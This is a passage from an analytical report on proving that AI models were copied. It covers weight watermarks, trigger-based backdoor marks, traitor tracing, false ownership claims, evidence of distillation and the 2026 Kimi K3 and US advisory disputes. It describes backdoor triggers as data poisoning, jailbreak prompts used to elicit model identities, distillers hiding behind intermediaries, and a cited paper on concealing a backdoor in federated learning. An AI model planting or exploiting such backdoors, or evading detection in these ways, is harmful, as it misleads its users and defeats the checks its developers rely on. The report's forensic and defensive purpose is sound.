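If the suspect model agrees with the accuser's model more than the first two groups do but no more than the third, stolen data would be enough to explain the result, without stolen weights. The last group, the known copies, shows whether the test can detect a copied model. If the known copies score no higher than the innocent controls, a low score for the suspect does not clear its makers.

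If the suspect scores higher than all 99 innocent controls, the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.01. But this p-value is valid only if the controls resemble what the rival would have built independently, and the accuser can only guess at the rival's data and training methods. Controls can correct for similar tasks, known public data and a known common ancestor, but not for a shared source the accuser has overlooked. For example, if both armies bought labelled images from the same supplier, controls trained on other images would understate how much two independently built models could agree, and make the suspect look like a copy.

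## Marks and records made before the copying

Comparisons of weights and behaviour rely on traces that training happens to leave, and a source that both sides share can leave many of the same traces. A developer who expects theft can plant a watermark, which an independent model would match only by chance. It can also register its models with an outsider, so that it can later prove when each one existed. The mark can be a coded pattern in the weights or a prearranged response to a secret input. (Developers can also mark the text that a language model writes, but that helps to trace the text.)

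### A coded pattern in the weights

A watermark in the weights is a string of bits, say 128 zeros and ones, that the developer reads with a secret key. Uchida and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The developer picks a layer, averages its filters (sets of weights that each respond to one visual pattern) into a list of numbers, and draws a random key with one row of multipliers per bit. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each number in the list by the matching multiplier in that bit's row and adds the products. A positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0.

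Suppose the list is 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the row is 1, 1 and −1. The sum is −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the code needs a 1 there, the developer adds a penalty to the training error that shrinks as the sum rises. Training might then change the list to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a sum of 0.1, making the bit 1. Networks usually have more weights than they need, so training can find values that hold the whole code and still let the network do its task.

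*Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) explains that the averaging makes the order of the filters irrelevant. But a thief who reorders the previous layer also rearranges the averaged list, and the examiner would have to restore the order before reading the code. Compiling can change the average too, so a developer should check that it can still read the mark from a compiled file. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (2022), Tondi, Costanzo and Barni instead set the weights at secret positions before training and hold them fixed while the rest of the network trains.

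MPAI, a standards body, tested Uchida's method on two image classifiers. The mark changed their error rates by 2 and 5 percent of the original value and lengthened training by about 17 percent. Every bit was readable, but when the training penalty that embeds the mark was one-tenth as strong, 14 and 25 percent of the bits were wrong.

### The chance of a false match

An unrelated model should match each bit of a random code half the time. The chance that it matches all but t of n bits is

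P = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are wrong. Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, prove this formula. With 128 bits and up to two errors, the numerator is 1 + 128 + 8,128, or 8,257, and the denominator is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

| Wrong bits allowed out of 128 | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 12 | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
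| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

If examiners recover a damaged code with 12 wrong bits, the p-value is about 8 × 10⁻²³. If they tried 1,000 combinations of keys and layers before finding the match, they should multiply the p-value by 1,000, which gives about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ and is still tiny.

Requiring a perfect match would be a mistake. Karim and colleagues calculate that a detector that reads each bit with 99.99 percent accuracy would then reject about one in 80 genuine 128-bit marks.

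The formula requires that the developer drew the code at random and that the suspect's makers could not have known it. It is then valid whatever pattern the suspect's weights follow, because the randomness is in the code. It is not guaranteed to be valid for a code that spells out a name, which some models might match unusually often. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) found that the theoretical error rate did not hold in practice for one audio watermark. For vision models, *RandMark* (2026) instead uses independent models to estimate how often their bits agree with the mark.

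A private mark also deals with the common-ancestor problem. If the accuser added the mark after downloading a public model, another army that downloaded the same model would not have it.

### A mark that records the time and place

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) study how thieves could compress a language model to smuggle it out of a data centre over the network. One defence they test is a 128-bit forensic watermark that records a time and an origin, such as a particular server. The watermark in a stolen copy would help to show when and where the theft happened.

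The method pads the message with zeros and adds check bits that let a decoder correct errors. It spreads the resulting code over randomly chosen weights in one layer by adding and subtracting small amounts in a secret pattern. It adjusts these changes so that, to a first approximation, they do not affect the model's error on sample text. The examiner reads the mark by correlating the weights with the secret pattern. Planting the mark takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and data are loaded, so an operator could add a new one every time a server loads the model.

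After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, a small amount, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. An error rate just under 3 percent would not guarantee recovery, because the 64 check bits can correct only about seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4 percent. Because 319 of the 447 message bits are padding, the design could easily be improved by using a code made for 128-bit messages, which could correct many more errors.

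Nobody appears to have tried this mark on a drone's detector. An entire small detector can have fewer weights than a single layer of a language model, so the same code would have less room in it and might need larger changes to the weights.

### A secret input with a prearranged answer

Adi and colleagues proposed the other kind of mark in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). The developer trains the model on its ordinary data and also on a small set of trigger images with deliberately wrong labels. In MPAI's illustration, the marked model labels an abstract picture "truck" with 97 percent confidence, while an unmarked model labels it "frog" with 10 percent confidence. A trigger can also be a pattern added to ordinary pictures, such as the small yellow square in *OVLA* (2023). When the square is pasted in a fixed place, the model gives the planted label whatever else the image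 shows.

Examiners can detect the mark without reading the weights, by feeding the trigger images to the suspect model and counting the planted answers it returns. Suppose there are 20 images, each with a label drawn at random from ten. An independent model would match at least ten of the labels with a probability of about 7 in a million. If the recogniser has only three possible labels, that probability rises to 9 percent, so the accuser would need many more images. The labels should also vary from image to image. If every trigger has a yellow square and the label "truck", a model that happens to mistake yellow squares for trucks will match them all.

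In MPAI's tests, a trigger mark changed both classifiers' error rates by 7 percent and lengthened training by 63 percent. A trigger mark also doesn't show whether a thief copied the model or stole the training images, triggers included, and trained a new model from scratch, since either model could give the planted answers. A mark in the weights avoids this ambiguity.

### Why a trigger is a poor choice for a weapon

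A trigger is a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model give a wrong answer. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes backdooring as a form of data poisoning. A trigger painted on a roof could make a target recogniser miss a rocket launcher or mistake a bus for one. The enemy may not have to discover the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that someone who alters images to fool a model will probably exploit the weakness by accident.

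Abstract trigger images that a drone's camera would never see are safer than a yellow square, but testers cannot check every scene that might resemble them. Proving theft would also mean showing the trigger to outsiders, which would leave every weapon using the marked model vulnerable until its makers replaced the model.

A mark in the weights seems preferable for weapons because it does not tie any input to a wrong answer. Revealing the key might help a thief remove the mark, but it would not show an enemy how to deceive the recogniser. The developer still has to test the marked model for lost accuracy, and investigators can read the mark only if they can extract the weights. A trigger might be easier to justify in a staff-planning language model that outsiders could only query, as long as an accidental or hostile activation could do little harm.

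### A different mark in each copy

A mark shared by every copy can show which group a leaked model came from but not which recipient's copy it was, as *EmbTracker* (2026) points out. Separate marks would have helped when Mistral's Miqu model leaked in January 2024. According to Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, an employee of a company with early access had put it online. A mark specific to that company would have identified the copy at once.

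An army could put a different mark in its master copy, each contractor's copy and each batch of drones. If a suspect model had the mark of a batch that had lost a drone, it could plausibly have been copied from the captured drone. If it had a contractor's mark, investigators would have reason to examine that contractor's servers and staff, though the contractor might have been hacked.

Recipients can weaken simple marks by averaging the weights of their copies. Karim and colleagues counter this with a Tardos code, which they test on a classifier that recognises jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. For each of 512 bit positions, the developer draws a secret probability and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. If a copy leaks, the developer scores each recipient by comparing their bits with those in the copy, and agreement on a rare bit counts for more. For example, if the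 probability is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and one with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's total averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 23, and the developer accuses only recipients who score above about 100.

With ten simulated recipients, the method correctly traced all 160 single copies. It also identified at least one culprit in 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies, without naming an innocent recipient. Larger groups could defeat the method. When eight recipients averaged their copies, a related test traced only 15 percent of the mixtures on the navigation data and none on ordinary pictures.

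The mark reduced each copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, which is a large loss for a weapon. It is also stored in scaling numbers that compilers usually fold into other weights, so it might be hard to read from a drone's compiled file.

Other methods give each recipient's copy of the model its own code, carried in the model's responses, so that the developer can trace a leak just by querying the leaked copy. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) proposes this for classifiers, and *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that ordinary marks of this kind do not reliably survive when copies are mixed. Triggers used for this purpose would pose the same risks in a weapon as any other triggers.

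Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a copy leaked from its recipient or from the server that issued it. A dishonest developer who knows a recipient's code could also plant it in another copy. Signed delivery receipts would help establish who received which copy.

### Who copied whom

Similarity between two models does not show which was copied from the other, but a mark planted in one of them before the copying can. If the accuser had copied the suspect's model, the accuser's private mark would not be expected in the suspect's weapon. However, the accuser could have added the mark to the recovered file, so the mark is only as convincing as the file's chain of custody.

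A thief can add its own mark to a stolen model, which then contains both the developer's mark and the thief's. Yao, Song and Jin suggest in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* that each side be asked for a version with only its own mark. The original developer should have one, while the thief's versions would also contain the developer's mark unless the thief had removed it.

A timestamped hash provides independent evidence of when a model existed. The developer hashes the model file together with a secret random number, then publishes the hash, which does not reveal the weights, or gives it to a trusted outsider. In a dispute, the developer shows the file and the number to a judge, who recomputes the hash. A match proves that the file existed by that date, but not who trained it, since a thief could register a stolen model. Developers should therefore register each version before sharing it.

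Signed training logs cover the period before the model was finished. The training computer signs each entry, which includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider prevents the developer from rewriting the whole chain later. The signatures do not prove that the entries were true when written.

Proof-of-learning is a way to check a developer's training records. The developer saves intermediate checkpoints, the order of the training data and the settings. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because chips round numbers differently, and a forger could try to exploit that tolerance. For a small detector, the verifier could repeat the entire training run from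 its random starting weights.

Without such records, examiners can look in the weights for signs of which model was derived from the other. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) uses the distance between models to find related ones and a separate score to pick the parent. But the examiner must already know whether each model came from broad training or later specialisation, which the two sides may dispute. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reconstructs whole families of language models, but it takes the root model as given, and in a dispute over two models the examiner has to find out which one is the root.

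A known public ancestor may help show which model came first. If a thief copies the accuser's model and adds unrelated changes as large as the accuser's own, the suspect model still contains all of the accuser's changes to the ancestor, while the accuser's model contains only half of the suspect model's changes. This asymmetry suggests that the suspect model came later, but it is only a clue, because further training can undo earlier changes and both models may descend from an unknown third one.

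### False ownership claims

A dishonest accuser can invent a mark after seeing the suspect's model. With the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 from the earlier example, anyone can choose multipliers that produce any bit they want. In the same way, they can make a key that reads any chosen code from any finished model. Triggers have a similar problem. *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022) notes that people can easily generate inputs that make a model give strange answers, and argues that a trigger with no encoded identity cannot serve as legal evidence.

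Yao and colleagues make forgery harder by computing the code as a hash of the key. Any change to the key produces an unpredictable new code, so a forger cannot gradually adjust the key until it fits. The code also determines which weights carry the mark. With a 256-bit code, they accept up to 29 wrong bits while keeping the chance of a successful forgery below 1 in 2¹²⁸. One of their test networks, MobileNet, which is small enough for phones, was 61.8 percent accurate with the mark and 61.1 percent accurate without it.

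An accuser that registers its marks in advance can show that it did not invent them afterwards. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the accuser registers its model and trigger set with a secure timestamp. If the suspect has also registered a model, the judge accepts the claim only if the accuser's date is earlier. An accused army will probably not have registered anything, so the accuser should at least be able to show that it registered before it first captured or otherwise obtained the suspect model.

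But Liu and colleagues found that an accuser can prepare a false claim in advance by registering slightly altered images that make many separately trained models give the same wrong answer. The accuser then waits for a rival's model to make those mistakes. These false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, including when the accused model was the one behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. *FIT-Print* reports similar success against three fingerprinting methods. Innocent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

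The judge should therefore also run the registered images through independently trained models as controls. If the controls also give the planted answers, the match is not evidence of copying. Drawing the labels at random after the accuser has fixed the images would also help, because the accuser could no longer choose answers that other models tend to give.

A random code in the weights avoids this attack, since it does not depend on mistakes that many models share. But Liu and colleagues left such marks out of their analysis because earlier work had found that the marks were not robust.

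## Copying through a model's answers

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers (distillation), comparing their weights would class the two as independent, and a mark hidden in the teacher's weights would not carry over to the student. Investigators therefore have to rely on the provider's records of who queried the teacher and on traces in the student's answers. Nearly all the public evidence concerns language models that people can query over the internet.

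Distillation is also a normal way to build a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI gives customers tools for it. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access for the benefit of a foreign adversary. An accuser therefore has to show that the student's makers both trained on the answers and obtained them without permission.

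### What the provider can see

A provider can record the text of each request, the account that sent it, the payment method and the network address. Accounts that look unrelated may share a payment method or send prompts built from the same template.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that Anthropic matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That match is better evidence of who was behind the accounts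 than the traffic figures, since ordinary customers also send many requests and switch quickly to new models.

Customers can hide their identity by sending requests through intermediaries, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. Some requests pass through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that get round geographic restrictions. Others go through cloud companies or aggregators, which are services that forward requests to many models and obscure the customer's details. If a provider blocks one route, the software automatically tries another. Each provider may then see only a fraction of the campaign, so the agencies want providers to share their findings.

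Even complete logs would not show what a customer did with the answers. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its own software, which could generate heavy traffic without any distillation. The content of the requests reveals more than their volume. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, in The Next Web, describes prompts that get a model to write out how it might have arrived at its previous answer. Such reasoning is valuable for training a student model, and few ordinary customers would need it for thousands of unrelated questions.

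The provider keeps the logs and is usually also the accuser. It could make its logs more convincing by letting an independent examiner read them and by depositing a hash of each day's records with an outsider, as a developer can with training logs.

### Traces in the student's text

A provider can watermark the text its model writes. At each step, a language model chooses among several plausible next tokens. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose tokens from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting those tokens. A student model trained on such text can pick up some of the same preference, according to research cited by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, in *Chinese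 Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

Suppose 50 percent of the tokens in unmarked text belong to the favoured half, compared with 51 percent in the student's text. In 1,000 tokens, this difference could easily arise by chance, but in 100,000 tokens its p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰. Examiners should count each repeated phrase only once, because a stock phrase that the model keeps using would otherwise inflate the result.

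A tiny p-value would show that the student had learned from watermarked text, but its developers may not have queried the teacher. People post AI-written text online, and developers collect billions of web pages. The provider could therefore use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. A match with that key would be hard to explain by web collection unless someone had published those accounts' answers.

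The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Distinctive errors sent to one group of accounts could also serve as marks. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would unknowingly get worse answers. Anthropic met similar opposition in June 2026, when it withdrew hidden limits on its Claude Fable 5 model after developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

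Without a planted mark, examiners can compare phrasing. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In scenarios that rewarded lying, Sonnet used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88 percent of its answers, Kimi in 11 percent and GPT-5.2 in none. Kimi used em dashes in 95 percent of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 92 percent, while Sonnet used none. On both habits, Kimi was closer to GPT-5.2 than to Sonnet. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and call the comparison exploratory. Fable 5 may also write differently from Sonnet 4.6.

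### Models that name the wrong maker

A model's answers sometimes identify it as another company's model. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to measure distillation by how often this happens. They asked eight models 50 questions, including "Which team or company developed you?" and translations of it. They put the questions inside jailbreak prompts, which are meant to bypass a model's training about what to say. A program repeatedly revised the prompts, and GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the facts about each model.

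Their strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored about 25 percent, and nearly a third of Qwen-Max's false claims involved Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious answers. The researchers checked samples by hand for four of the models and agreed with GPT-4o mini on at least 96 percent of the answers it had flagged as false claims.

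Most of the recorded false claims were therefore real, but the wording of the prompts may have suggested many of them. Excluding prompts with identity-related keywords reduced DeepSeek-V3's score from 25 to 7 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreak prompts involve role-play or strong hints. *STEMMA* (2026), a later study, replaces the jailbreak prompts with indirect questions written by hand.

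It is also doubtful that the score measures distillation. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's answers, yet the model mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, which the strict score did not count. The highest score in the comparison of model versions was 28.8 percent, for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. After the further training that makes a model follow instructions, it scored 8.2 percent, and the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 went from 21.1 percent to zero. The score may therefore depend largely on how thoroughly the developer taught the model its own name, and a company that had distilled a rival's model could easily do the same.

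Lee and colleagues themselves offer an innocent explanation for the base models' mistakes. Developers train these models mostly on public web data, which contains a lot of text written by other models. A conversation copied from a web page can teach a model to answer "I am ChatGPT" even if its developers never queried ChatGPT.

The paper's second measure has a similar weakness. Another model rates how similar two models' answers are in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B, which the paper treats as having undergone little distillation, scored 3.73 against GPT-4o. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had openly trained on R1's answers scored only 3.77 against R1 on problems from the same collection. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the reference models differ, but a measure that barely separates these cases would be poor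 evidence against a company.

False names are also common. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models named another model at least once in 56 attempts. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek's assistant in another. The reasoning applied to Qwen-Max would imply that Anthropic had distilled both. If none of the 102 models had been distilled from another model, one false name would favour distillation by a likelihood ratio of at most 102/38, or about 2.7. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the 38 may have been distilled, but nobody knows how many.

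### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. In the test described in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the model called itself Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July and Kimi in all ten runs on 20 July. Moonshot had apparently changed its service between those dates. Examiners should therefore save such answers as soon as they appear, and preferably test a saved copy of the weights.

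The same post describes a separate study by Ryan Greenblatt. When Greenblatt supplied the beginning of an answer, K3 continued it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 probably did not learn them from the models' descriptions of themselves. The names also appear in public documentation and in programs that call the models. The name quoted here belongs to a model from November 2025, not to Fable 5. The post concludes that the false identity shows Claude material in K3's training but "is not proof of a distillation".

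US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific accusation on 21 July, telling Fox Business that the administration was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models. In the remarks MeriTalk quoted, he did not identify the models or explain how anyone found the watermarks. If Bessent meant a statistical watermark checked with a provider's key, it could be strong evidence that a model had learned from that provider's text. If he meant that the models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, the evidence is weak. Cheung treats the findings of Lee and colleagues as support for Bessent's claim, but Lee and colleagues did not test for watermarks.

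The next day, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", and called such distillation stealing (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). He presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The government may have intelligence it prefers not to reveal, but outsiders cannot assess it.

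Moonshot denied the allegation and said K3 came from its own innovations. One of its employees, Randy Xian, argued that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which left only 15 days to train a new model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output.

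Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release. Goldman was already reporting developers' complaints about the model on 10 June. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Counting from 10 June, Moonshot had at least five weeks, and Fable was publicly available for about half of that time.

Five weeks is very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, so the dates limit how much of K3's ability could have come from Fable. They do not rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have trained most of K3 beforehand and added Fable's answers in a final round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could make a stronger case by showing an independent examiner a checkpoint with a trusted timestamp from before Fable's release. If that version performed about as well as the finished K3,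 Fable's contribution must have been small.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the accusations "lack any actual evidence", and cited the short interval between the releases. It also said, without offering evidence, that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The dispute could have practical consequences, since the US administration has considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

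### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also repeat the allegation about Fable and K3, and argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

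The advisory lists the models the companies allegedly used and the skills they allegedly wanted, which for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, sample requests or tests of the finished models that an outsider could check. The Moonshot entry also lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it would not require access to OpenAI's servers.

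The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
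| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for models such as V3.2, which it could have trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But then the campaign must have continued after mid-2025, and the advisory should have named those versions, but it describes R1 as "released in early 2025". At least one of the dates, the list of teachers and the list of students must be wrong or incomplete, so the advisory's lists are not a reliable record of which model trained which. This does not clear DeepSeek, which could have distilled GPT-4o in 2024 and the newer models later. Fox News's *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K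 fake accounts* reports that in February OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek employees of using third-party routers to harvest ChatGPT's answers.

The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered, paid for or controlled them. Whether awareness could make a state legally responsible is a separate question. The Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

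### What Chinese military papers state

Some of the best evidence of military use comes from Chinese researchers' own academic papers and patents. Baptista reviewed more than 80 of them for Reuters, and MyJoyOnline carries the full report. Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the Jamestown material with Reuters, which checked the academic literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. The two reviews overlap heavily, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The table lists five of their cases.

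| Researchers | Use of distillation | US model named |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Training a local model to summarise program code | GPT-3.5 |
| North University of China, which has links to the weapons industry | Generating training data for a social media classifier | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | Improving a model with eight generated answers per question | InstructGPT |
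| National University of Defense Technology | Shrinking an image model to run on drones | None reported |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Running target recognition on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation | None reported |

In the first three cases, the researchers stated which US model they used, so investigators don't have to infer it from phrasing or logs. The Unit 96941 paper also gives a military motive. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used GPT-3.5's summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely within military networks. But the paper describes an experiment, not a fielded system, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared in 2025.

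Neither of the two cases closest to weapons involves a named US model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and these researchers may have done the same. The word "distillation" in a paper about drones is therefore not evidence of foreign copying.

It can also be uncertain who the researchers are. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung, apparently discussing the same paper, suggests that the researchers' unit may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, because the force's unit numbers begin with 96.

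Cheung's endnotes need checking before anyone relies on them. Three of the references appear to be swapped with one another, as do the authors' names in the text.

| Claim in the text | Paper in its endnote | Endnote that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers hid commands in images of tanks and warships (note 9) | Attacks on neural network watermarks | 13 |
| PLA researchers found ways to remove watermarks (note 10) | Text classification on limited hardware | 9 |
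| North University of China researchers distilled Claude (note 13) | Prompt injection in military command systems | 10 |

These look like editing mistakes, and Reuters' account supports the claim about Claude. But the note for that claim leads to the wrong authors and paper, which is a serious risk when the purpose is to identify who copied what.

The more important problem is with note 4, which Cheung cites as a case in which concealing a model's origins was "an explicit goal". The paper's title concerns backdoor attacks in federated learning, a method in which several parties jointly train one model by each submitting changes to it. According to Cheung's endnote, the researchers used distillation to make a tampered model harder to detect. Hiding a backdoor from the other parties is different from hiding that a model learned from GPT or Claude. The paper on removing watermarks is more relevant,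 although its title refers to watermarks in neural networks, which may not mean watermarks in text.

Claims about systems in service require more steps of inference. Reuters reported, in an article carried by BusinessWorld, that a dozen PLA tenders indicated the use of DeepSeek models, though it could not verify every tender it covered. A tender records what a military unit wanted to buy. To conclude that a fielded system contains knowledge taken from an American model, an investigator would also have to show that the unit received the system, that the system runs a particular DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek trained that model on the American model's answers.

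A small target recogniser would show few of the signs found in language models. It produces no text that could identify its maker, and a drone in the field sends no queries to a foreign provider. But a developer could upload thousands of photographs to a commercial vision model, have it label the vehicles, and train a detector on the results. The provider's logs might contain the photographs and the labels. If the recovered detector repeated unusual mistakes from those labels, and detectors trained on independent labels did not, the logs and the shared mistakes together would be much better evidence of distillation than either alone.

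## What retraining and disguise do to the evidence

A copied model has usually been changed by the time it reaches a weapon. Its new owners may fine-tune it on their own images, remove parts to make it faster, round its weights and compile it for ordinary engineering reasons. They may also alter it to hide where it came from. Which evidence survives these changes depends on whether it lies in the exact values of the weights, their order, the calculation they perform together, or the model's outputs.

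The table below collects measurements, mostly from language models. Direct weight comparison means HuRef's plain cosine similarity, which averaged 0.034 between unrelated models in tests by Tang and colleagues. SELF measures distance, and anything under 24 counts as a match. TrFP and FNF measure similarity, with a threshold of 0.5. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught four models prearranged answers to ten secret prompts, and most of the planted-mark figures show how often the models still gave those answers. They also tested ProFlingo, a behaviour test that searches for odd prompts that make one particular model give a chosen answer. Its initial success rate was 74 percent.

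Entries in italics are deductions. A dash marks a combination that none of the papers behind the table measured, although others may have.

| Change | Code comparison | Direct weight comparison | Invariant fingerprints | Behaviour tests | Planted marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | *Unaffected* | Did not run on packed weights | TrFP 0.88 | ProFlingo 62% at 4 bits; ModelDiff 12 of 12 at 8 bits | 99.5% at 4 bits |
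| Fine-tuning (up to 1.8 billion tokens) | *Unaffected* | Above 0.99 | SELF 0.5–0.9; TrFP above 0.999 | ProFlingo 38% | 98% |
| Long further training (13–700 billion tokens) | *Unaffected* | 0.93 falling to 0.51 | SELF 1.2–12.7; TrFP above 0.999 | – | – |
| Pruning | *Unaffected* | 0.02–0.03 with whole units removed; 0.96 with scattered weights removed | SELF 2.8–23.3; TrFP 0.88 or higher | ProFlingo 63% with a fifth removed | 90% with a fifth removed |
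| Merging | *Unaffected* | 0.999 | SELF 2.1–2.2; TrFP 0.81 | ProFlingo 44% at 70:30 | 58% at 70:30 |
| Reordering of units | *Unaffected* | 0.04–0.09 | SELF 0.005; TrFP 0.997 | *Unaffected* | *Triggers unaffected; marks in weights may need the order restored* |
| Change of architecture | *Mostly unaffected* | *Only part by part* | FNF 0.57 (SOLAR-10.7B) | – | – |
| Distillation into a fresh model | *Matches only if code was also taken* | *Lost* | *Lost* | All 12 of ModelDiff's failures | *Marks in weights lost; text watermarks may pass on* |
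| Training from scratch on stolen data | *Matches only if code was also taken* | No match (p from 0.06 to 0.93) | No clear match (0.03 to 0.81) | – | *Triggers pass on if the stolen data include them* |

The entries in the code column vary little because retraining a model does not change the program around it. Only rewriting the code would weaken that evidence.

### Rounding and further training

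Quantization changes each weight slightly but not its position, so most evidence survives. Tang and colleagues could not run the direct comparison on quantized files, which store packed codes instead of ordinary numbers, but an examiner could first convert the codes back into approximate weights.

The table leaves out one set of quantization results because they look too good. Zhang and colleagues report the same SELF distance, 0.0156, from Llama 2 7B to its 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The distances for their two Qwen versions are also identical, at 0.0041. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the 4-bit versions should be noticeably further from the originals than the 8-bit versions are. The program may have read the same unrounded weights both times.

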